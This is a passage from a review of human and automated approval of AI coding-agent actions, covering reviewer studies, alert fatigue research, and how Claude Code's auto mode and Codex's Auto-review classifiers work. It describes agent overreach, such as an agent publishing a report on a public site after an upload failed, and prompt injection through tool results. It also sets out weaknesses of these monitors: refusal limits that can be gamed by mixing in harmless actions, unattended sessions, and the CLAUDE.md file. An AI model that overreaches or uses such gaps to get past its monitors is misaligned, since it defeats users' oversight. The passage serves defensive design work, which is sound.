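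After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group differed reliably from the people who decided on every action, but not from the people who had model review. The session took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk.

### Checking finished work

A person who approves single commands has little information to judge them by. Reviewers of finished work have more to inspect, but they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers, most of intermediate skill, six short Python tasks each and a coding agent that wrote the first version. Two of the six programs were correct, two had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a hidden fault that the checks did not catch.

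The programmers could read, run and edit the code, and question the agent about it. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). For 34 of the 43 faults they did not fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The trouble was mostly with what they checked. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did something beyond running the compulsory checks. But in 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases the programmer tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the fault. The programmer recognised the fault in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (Two more fixes came by other routes.)

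One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. The supplied example would not reveal this error, but a test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, the programmer has to ask what could go wrong with this particular task, and someone asked to approve a single command rarely has the time or tools to do that.

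Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

An obvious failure may make people more careful for a short time. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between, though the second figure comes from only six people. If this effect is real, a single success is enough to make a reviewer less careful, which is worrying for approval queues where nearly every request is harmless.

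The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults Dissanayake and colleagues planted, since the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The programmers also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier programs had done. Because the programmers reviewed whole programs, the results apply more to inspecting staged changes than to approving single actions.

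### Showing the reviewer more

The newest experiment varied what the reviewer saw but kept the dangers the same. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them malicious. Many of the dangers came from earlier steps. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is harmless, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

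Each version of the request went to 20 people.

| What the request showed | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the effect of the action | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

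People given more information clearly refused more malicious requests, but they took twice as long and refused a few more harmless ones. The benefit of arranging the facts around the effect is less certain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were an estimated 8 percentage points lower with this arrangement than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. When the danger passed through several earlier steps, people refused 23 of 30 malicious requests with each version.

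The description of the effect was always correct in this experiment. In real use, a monitoring program would have to produce it, and the one that Hossain and colleagues built detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer who trusts the description could easily approve one of the 13 violations that the program missed. Hossain and colleagues say researchers should next test how people respond to wrong or incomplete descriptions.

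### Why the catch rates differ so much

Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands, while the people who decided on every action in Yan's study blocked 60% of the overreach. Session length explains only part of this gap, since Anthropic's testers refused 17% even early in a session.

People's main task at the time probably matters more. Anthropic's testers were doing coding work, and approval requests interrupted it. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study also had no other task. Most users of coding agents are more like Anthropic's testers, because they have other work they want to finish.

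How often people see dangerous requests is another likely cause. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous request in a session, whereas overreach made up 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study and malicious requests made up half of those in Hossain's. People who often see suspicious requests have good reason to stay alert. Yet this effect doesn't appear within Yan's study. Under model review, 7 of every 10 requests were overreach, and people blocked slightly less of it than those who saw 7 in 18. None of these experiments varied the frequency on purpose, so research on older warning systems provides better evidence.

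Plain language also helps people judge a request, but only if it describes the dangerous part. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", while a shell command may mean little even to a developer in a hurry. But Hossain's volunteers refused just 45% of malicious requests when they saw a short description, because it left out where the file had come from.

None of the participants had much to lose. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that a serious task would have got more checking. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise said that how closely they watched an agent depended on perceived risk, trust in the agent, time and fatigue. Real users might therefore catch more dangerous actions than paid testers do. But they might also catch fewer, because they may be more tired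 and have usually approved hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one arrives. The 97% approval rate in Anthropic's usage data doesn't show which is true, since most of those requests were presumably safe.

Whoever runs a study chooses the dangers and the display, and these choices can change the result a lot even when the researchers are honest. In Hossain's experiment, changing only the display raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%. Anthropic stood to gain from a low figure for human reviewers, and it tested them with the kind of request on which people probably do worst. Hossain and colleagues tested an interface of their own design, and it performed best. Yan had no sponsor and no product to promote, but wrote the overreach actions and decided what counted as overreach. A company that relies on an approval queue would learn more from testing its own reviewers on its own requests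 than from any of these percentages.

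## What older warnings and alerts show about attention

Researchers studied how people respond to browser warnings, app permissions, drug alerts and X-ray images long before people had to approve agents' commands. Some of these tasks resemble agent approvals more closely than others. Browsers warn only when they detect a possible danger, much as an action classifier might send only suspicious actions to a person. Holding every action for review is closer to baggage screening, where nearly every bag is harmless and the screener has to find the exceptions.

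### Attention to a repeated warning

Habituation means responding less to something after encountering it repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured it with brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated each warning's severity. Eye tracking showed that their gaze rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

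Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment to test whether looking less at warnings leads to worse decisions. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked Android apps from what seemed to be an independent app store. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and had used a quiz to check that they knew this. Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the refusal rate fell from 87% to 76%.

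This is probably the best older evidence about approval queues. The students knew the right answer, so poor understanding can't explain the decline, and they saw fewer than five warnings a day. Habituation may not fully explain it either, because some students may have installed a few risky apps, seen nothing bad happen and concluded that the danger was small. An agent's user can reach the same conclusion after hundreds of harmless approvals. The experiment was also easier than real use in one respect, because risky permissions were more common, appearing in 37% of the warnings.

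Vance and colleagues summarize an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) that closely resembles Anthropic's. People dismissed the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and then its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A 2014 follow-up found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. This supports the view that repetition caused the decline within sessions among Anthropic's 1,053 testers.

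### Browser warnings and app permissions

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to 25.4 million real warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. The warnings filled the page, and users could leave or click through to the site.

| Reason for the warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7% | 23% |
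| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9% | 18% |
| Browser could not verify the site's identity | 33% | 70% |

People do heed some warnings. Most users turned back at the warnings in the first two rows, nearly all of which were correct. Identity warnings, by contrast, usually come from a badly configured site rather than an attacker, so many people who clicked through made a reasonable choice. Click-through rates therefore don't measure how often people missed a real threat. Similarly, approval rates for coding agents don't measure how often users missed a harmful action.

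Much of the gap between 33% and 70% may come from how the browsers counted rather than from the design of the warnings. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. That person clicks through 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some sensitive sites outright, which could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

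Google later found better evidence that a warning's design matters. It tested a new identity warning that used visual cues to favour the safe choice. After its release in Chrome 37, the share of people who heeded identity warnings rose from 37% to 62%.

Requiring extra clicks did little to stop people from dismissing browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to pass a malware warning and Firefox one, yet Chrome's users clicked through more often. For identity warnings, Firefox required three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary. Users also clicked "Help me understand", which opened a further explanation, on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. If an approval request hides the affected files behind a "details" link, people probably won't open it any more often.

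Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. The most common identity error made up 56% of those warnings in Chrome, and users clicked through 82% of them, about half within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those, about half within 2.7 seconds. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to common warnings, but an expired certificate may also be more surprising because it often appears on a site that worked the day before.

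Earlier laboratory studies of a similar Firefox warning found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, compared with 33% in the field. In one of them, 46% of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Changes to the warning's wording may explain part of the difference, but the difference is still a reason to think that Anthropic's paid testers did worse than real users would in an equally long session.

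Permission lists on early Android phones drew much less attention than browser warnings. The phone showed one for each app a user installed, whether or not anything was wrong. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, watched people install apps and surveyed users online. According to slides by Egelman (2012), a member of the team, 17% of the people in the laboratory looked at the permissions, and 42% did not know the lists existed. An agent that asks before every action gives its user the same reason to stop looking, because a request doesn't indicate whether the action is unusual.

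### Drug alerts, workload and repetition

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software can warn that it interacts badly with another drug the patient takes. Doctors override most of these alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated an average override rate of 80%, and *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) put it at 90%.

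Many overrides are correct, for example because the doctor already knows about the interaction and is monitoring the patient. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90%, so the average override rate is a poor measure of safety. Alerts can be useful even when doctors reject most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that prescribing improved in 58 of 69 studies. Randomised trials, the stronger design, found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56).

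Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York, including 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. People often blame overrides on overwork, but clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments accepted about the same share of reminders as their colleagues.

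The first of these effects is large enough to matter when designing a queue. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per appointment. If one more reminder per appointment reduced the acceptance rate by 30%, the clinician would accept about 8% fewer in total, despite receiving more. This resembles the earlier worked example, in which a reviewer stopped more dangerous actions by seeing only the riskiest requests. However, Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients with more urgent problems. Yearly appointment counts also don't measure how rushed someone was at a particular moment, so tiredness may still have had an effect.

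Ancker and colleagues then checked whether responses to six new reminders declined over time. Only responses to the reminder about flu vaccination in older patients peaked early and then dropped, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But in an earlier study they cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors accepted 60% to 66% of alerts about a patient's genetic response to painkillers each year from 2020 to 2024. It seems people can keep responding to an alert for years if it is usually relevant to what they are doing.

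An alert's relevance depends partly on when it appears. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another reason. A developer who gets an approval request while writing code is also trying to do something else.

Stopping repeat alerts is an obvious remedy, but it is riskier with agents than with doctors. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, but they may have been standing by a sound decision. With an agent, the same command can do something different if the agent has edited the script it runs since the user last approved it. A system that remembers approvals therefore needs to check that both the command and the script are unchanged.

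### When dangerous cases are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of these misses happen because people respond too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who rarely see a target get used to answering "no" very quickly, and that they caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A hold period of a few seconds after each approval might let an agent's user correct the same kind of mistake.

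Haste is less likely to explain errors by experienced radiologists. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe report slipping 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, half of them with cancer, and missed 12%. The second reading was also a test with no patients waiting for results, so the rarity of cancer in normal screening may not explain the whole gap.

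How often each particular kind of danger appears matters too. Mitroff and Biggs used data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with what the rarest items looked like. Unfamiliarity would also be a problem when checking agents' actions, since a developer may have learned to look out for commands that delete folders but never have seen one that sends a password to a public website.

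Given these results, the higher catch rates in approval experiments look optimistic. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were malicious. If only one in a thousand had been, people would probably have refused a smaller share of the malicious ones, but we can't calculate how much smaller from the X-ray results. Closer attention would also help less with commands than with scans, because a short command may not reveal what it will do.

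### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A person may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. *Automation bias* (2012), a review of 74 studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, pooled results on clinical decision software and found that wrong advice from the software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

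This differs from habituation because it can affect someone's first decision. An agent's request is a recommendation, and the agent usually has a good record by the time it proposes something dangerous. Adding a model's verdict could make the problem worse. If a classifier labels an action "low risk", the person may check it less carefully, and so would tend to miss the same dangerous actions the classifier misses. The comparison with clinical advice is imperfect because doctors generally form their own view of a patient, while an agent's user may know only what the agent has told them about the command.

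Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Most coding agents would fall outside both groups. Being aware of the bias is also a weak safeguard if the reviewer has no independent way to check the action.

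### Which changes helped

Showing fewer alerts is the most popular remedy, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that it worked. One American medical centre stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The share of orders that triggered any medication alert fell from 26% to 16%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. Because there were far fewer alerts, the total number accepted probably fell by about a tenth. The effect on patient safety depends on which alerts the doctors no longer saw.

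A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units measured how often patients received high-risk drug combinations, which is closer to a measure of safety. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Patients then received 12% fewer of them, after adjustment for other differences. Four of the units had no drug-combination alerts before the switch, so part of the benefit came from adding good alerts rather than removing bad ones.

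Making serious alerts look different may also help. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same alerts. One hospital displayed them differently depending on severity, and doctors there complied with 29% of moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the other. They also complied with 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34%, but their software did not let them override those. This supports using fixed rules to block the few actions that are never acceptable, before anyone is asked to approve them.

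Blocking too much can also be dangerous. The University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had received necessary treatment late, though none came to harm. A strict gate could similarly delay an agent that is trying to stop a failing server, so an authorised person needs a quick way to override it.

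Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline among the students in Vance and colleagues' study but didn't stop it. Their survey of earlier research also mentions an experiment in which people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed position at random. Random changes would soon irritate people who receive dozens of requests a day from an agent. It seems better to save a striking design for unusual requests, so that the change in appearance also signals that a request is unusual.

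Many browser users clicked through identity warnings in under two seconds. A forced pause would prevent approvals that fast, but a person can spend the pause looking at another window. The failure of extra clicks suggests that slowing approval won't help much unless the delay also gives people a reason to reconsider.

In laboratory searches, people miss fewer rare targets when researchers add known targets and tell them afterwards whether they found them. The benefit depends on how often the planted targets match the real ones, and it carries over only weakly to other kinds of target. A company that plants the same fake deletion command every week as a test would mostly train its reviewers to spot deletions. It would do better to draw its tests from many kinds of incident, including leaks and messages to the wrong person, and to replace them as reviewers learn to recognise them.

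## How a model decides whether an action may run

A classifier doesn't tire of approval requests as people do, but it can only judge from the information and instructions it gets. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review differ in how much the reviewing model reads and which actions it reviews.

An agent at Anthropic tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. This is typical overreach, since the user presumably wanted to share the report, but not with everyone.

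### Which actions reach Claude Code's classifier

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers commands that the user's rules allow and tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and external tools.

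The user's rules could easily defeat this arrangement. A developer tired of prompts may have allowed every command that begins with "python", and a Python script can do almost anything. Auto mode therefore suspends broad rules like this while it is on, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests. Edits to a few sensitive files, including Git's internal files and Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even if a rule allows them, because a small change there could affect what runs later.

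Anthropic doesn't leave the worst deletions to the classifier. If Claude Code recognises a command that would delete the user's home folder or the whole disk, Anthropic has the terminal ask the user, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. (This check recognises only certain commands, so other commands can still delete the same folders.)

The public upload would normally reach the classifier, because it needs a shell command or a web request. But if the user had a narrow rule allowing uploads to that site, the command would run without review. Users can prevent this with a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds a short wait each time.

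### A quick check, then a careful one

The classifier first gives a one-word answer, block or allow, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but let a few additional dangerous actions through.

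Checking in two stages takes little compute because most actions need only the first stage's one-word answer. The two prompts also differ only in their last instruction, so the server can reuse most of its computation from the first stage in the second. However, the second stage can only overturn blocks. If the first stage allows a dangerous action, the classifier doesn't check it again, so the first stage needs to be more cautious.

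The March version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. In many sessions, Anthropic's server reviews actions while it handles the agent's own requests, instead of in separate classifier calls. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses it.

### Block rules and the user's consent

The classifier's instructions have a fixed part and lists that users can change. One list describes the user's trusted environment, which by default includes only the project folder and the servers already linked to it. Other lists contain the kinds of action to block and the exceptions.

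Many block rules concern destruction or leaks, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside the company. Others cover disabling logs, running code from unknown sources, and skipping the usual review before changing a shared system. By November, the list had become very detailed, with rules against forcing a security test to pass and against sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window, which would let the agent operate its own controls. The exceptions cover routine steps, such as installing packages that the project already lists.

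The fixed part tells the classifier to judge an action by its effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must evaluate the script's contents. It must also treat a chain of commands as a single action.

Anthropic now distinguishes hard denials from ordinary blocks. Nothing the user writes in the conversation can override a hard denial. An exception or a specific request from the user for that action can override an ordinary block.

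Judging whether the user has authorised an action is difficult, because asking for a result, such as a tidier repository, doesn't authorise every way of getting it. The classifier should treat "can we fix this?" as a question. An approval covers one action unless the user says it also covers future ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

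Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes the review has happened. But the classifier looks for the restriction in the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code drops old messages to shorten a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

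By default, the classifier treats public code-sharing sites as outside the trusted environment. Sending code or secrets to an outside site triggers a hard denial, so a user who wants to publish such a report has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The user can clear some other sharing rules by naming both the file and the destination.

### What the classifier doesn't read

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple look-ups) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls before passing the conversation to the classifier.

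It removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to allow a bad action. An agent might write that the user "implicitly approved this earlier" when the user did not. It removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's text. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a website "for validation", and the agent tries to. The classifier doesn't receive the file's text, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask to send passwords anywhere.

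Anthropic tested two other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also read the explanations and tool results, it did worse on examples of overreach, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The main drawback of withholding tool results is that the classifier often can't check facts. If an agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Similarly, a command may delete a folder whose path is stored in a variable. If the classifier doesn't have the source of the variable's value, it blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it.

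This matters most for honest mistakes. Claude Code later added a check that gives the classifier a fact it had lacked. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs "git status" itself and shows the classifier whether there is any. This works well because the agent can't invent the answer and an attacker has little chance to influence it.

Repository visibility is harder to determine. The rules now distinguish public from private repositories, since an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. But the classifier treats a repository as private unless its address or something in the conversation shows otherwise. If the agent looks up whether the repository is public, the answer comes back as a tool result, which the classifier that Claude Code calls doesn't receive.

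Claude Code ignores classifier settings stored in a project, because otherwise a downloaded project could come with its own permissions. But the classifier does read a project's CLAUDE.md file. This looks like a weak point, because someone could try to influence the classifier through that file, though hard denials should still apply.

In the upload case, the classifier wouldn't see the error message from the internal drive, but it would see both upload commands and could detect that the user never mentioned the second destination. It would be harder to judge whether the report is confidential. If the agent wrote the report during the session, its text is part of an earlier tool call, so the classifier can read it. If the report already existed, the classifier may see only the file name.

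### Incoming content and delegated work

The agent itself reads tool results, so instructions planted in them can still mislead it. A separate scan checks these results first. If some text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the scan leaves it in place but adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and follow the user's request. To succeed, an attack has to get past the scan, mislead the agent, and lead to an action that the classifier accepts as safe and in line with what the user wanted.

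An agent can delegate part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. In the subagent's conversation, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so a classifier that read only this conversation would treat whatever the first agent asked for as authorised by the user. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the subagent starts, when the classifier can still compare them with the user's own words.

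The classifier then reviews the subagent's actions in the usual way. When the subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews its work as a whole, because planted text may have misled the subagent. If this final check finds a problem, the first agent still receives the subagent's report, but with a warning at the top. By then the subagent's actions have run, so the warning can only affect what the first agent does next.

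### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

Codex's reviewer judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, gives as examples a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network request and an edit outside the permitted folders. A script that stays within the sandbox runs without review, whereas auto mode would normally send the command to run it to its classifier.

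The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. Trębacz and colleagues explain that developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, so it may treat the need for approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether the action should run. Keeping this decision separate also makes it easier to test and improve. However, the two agents may still make the same mistakes if their models are similar.

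The two companies' reviewers get quite different information:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except simple look-ups | Relevant ones |
| Agent's visible explanations | No | Yes |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Other facts | Claude Code supplies a few, such as Git status | The reviewer can make read-only checks |

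Codex's reviewer should therefore be better at catching some honest mistakes. If an agent tries to delete a job, the reviewer can read the list that the job came from or look up who owns it, although OpenAI notes that it rarely makes such checks. But it may also read an attacker's text, along with the agent's case for the action, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Anthropic found that more information made its classifier worse, but this doesn't settle which design is better, because the test was about overreach, where the user's words often matter more than facts about the system.

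OpenAI's staff use a version with a list of expected network destinations. OpenAI blocks some other destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The reviewer can on its own approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

With this set-up, the internal drive would presumably be on the list of expected destinations, while the public site would need approval. The reviewer could read the error message from the failed upload and open the report to see whether it was private. It would also read any update in which the agent described a public link as a harmless workaround. The default policy blocks private data from going to untrusted destinations, so the reviewer should refuse the upload if the report is private. But if the user had given the sandbox open internet access, the upload could run without review.

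### After a refusal

Both systems give the agent a reason so that it can continue with the task. In Claude Code, the reason is now usually the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Anthropic also instructs the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

Codex gives the agent the reviewer's explanation and tells it not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. After the refused upload, trying a second public site would break this instruction, but saving the report locally and telling the user that the internal drive had failed would be fine.

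An agent might not follow these instructions, so both systems also count refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

The longer limits have different weaknesses. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that took only harmless actions would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty refusals after about 5,000 actions. Codex avoids this because old refusals drop out of its count. But an agent that mixed dangerous requests with enough harmless ones could collect nine refusals in every fifty reviews without reaching Codex's limit.

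The earlier calculation implies that a dangerous action has a fair chance of getting through even if the agent has only three attempts. The chance is probably lower if the agent repeats almost the same command, since the classifier would tend to produce the same result each time.

Anthropic has weakened the limit for sessions that run without a user. In March, Claude Code ended such a session when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working, although the refused action doesn't run. This is convenient for overnight jobs, but it lets an agent keep looking for a way past the classifier while nobody is watching.

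Users can overrule some refusals. In Codex, they can approve one retry of a refused action. The reviewer takes this approval into account, but can refuse again if its policy doesn't allow users to authorise that kind of action. In Claude Code, users can mark a refused action for retry, and the agent then receives a message that it may try again.

### Checkers built from written policies

Auto mode's rules are mostly written in ordinary prose, which a model has to interpret for each action. Some researchers instead turn policies into rules that a computer can execute, and use a model for only part of the decision or not at all.

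*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the program asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or tell the agent's own model to reconsider. That last response returns the decision to the model that proposed the action, which OpenAI wanted to avoid.

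For the upload, a company could write a rule that requires the user's permission before a Python script sends a file to a site outside an approved list. This would cover public sites the rule's author had never heard of. But the rule would not apply if the agent used a shell command instead of Python.

In *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a model extracts rules from existing documents, such as laws and company handbooks, splits vague rules into parts that are easier to check, and merges duplicates. The system then groups the rules by the actions they govern. When an agent proposes an action, a model decides which of the relevant conditions are true, and code checks the rules against these answers.

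Each rule has a weight, which the system learns from examples. It scores the situation with the action and the situation without it, using

P = (1/Z) · exp(sum of the weights of the satisfied rules)

where Z is a constant that scales the scores. The action may run if

P(with the action) − P(without it) ≥ ε

The operator chooses the threshold ε. If it is slightly negative, an action can run even if it breaks a low-weight rule. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute could cause many false alarms. But the system may not enforce a correct prohibition if its weight is too low.

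If the company's handbook forbade publishing internal documents, ShieldAgent could turn this into a rule about uploads. A model would still have to decide whether the report was internal and the site public. If the model got both right and the rule had enough weight, ShieldAgent would block the upload and name the rule.

Before the agent starts, the "Decision Gate" in *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses a large model to turn the policy into program code and a list of yes-or-no questions for each tool that changes data. The code checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. A separate model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether a customer asked to cancel a booking. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if the model puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. Doubtful cases therefore go through, whereas the first stage of auto mode tends to block them.

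If an action fails the check, the agent receives feedback and can try again, but after two refusals its next proposal runs unchecked. An agent that kept proposing the public upload would succeed on the third attempt. The gate can help a customer-service agent correct its mistakes, but it can't reliably stop an agent that persists.

It also misses errors that the policy doesn't cover. In a set of 101 incorrect actions, 42 failed none of the questions, because the questions were based on the company's policy and not on the user's request. Auto mode's consent test is meant to catch this kind of error.

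In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) use a model to write the rules but not to apply them. They found that the model's rules often didn't work. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that the agent needed to authenticate the user. Automatic checks for faults like this repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer.

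Their gate can use tool results more safely than a classifier because program code extracts specific facts and ignores any persuasive text around them. For example, one rule lets a banking agent pay only accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. This stops the agent from paying an attacker's account from a planted message, but it also blocks a genuine payment if the account number appears only on the bill. A similar rule for uploads would block the public site, but also a legitimate new drive whose address was in a colleague's email.

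These policy checkers suit agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings, for which a company already has written rules. The user of a coding agent rarely has a policy for every tool the agent might use, and much of what they want appears only in the conversation. *LEANGUARD* (2026) lets developers prove properties of their rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but it doesn't supply the missing rules.

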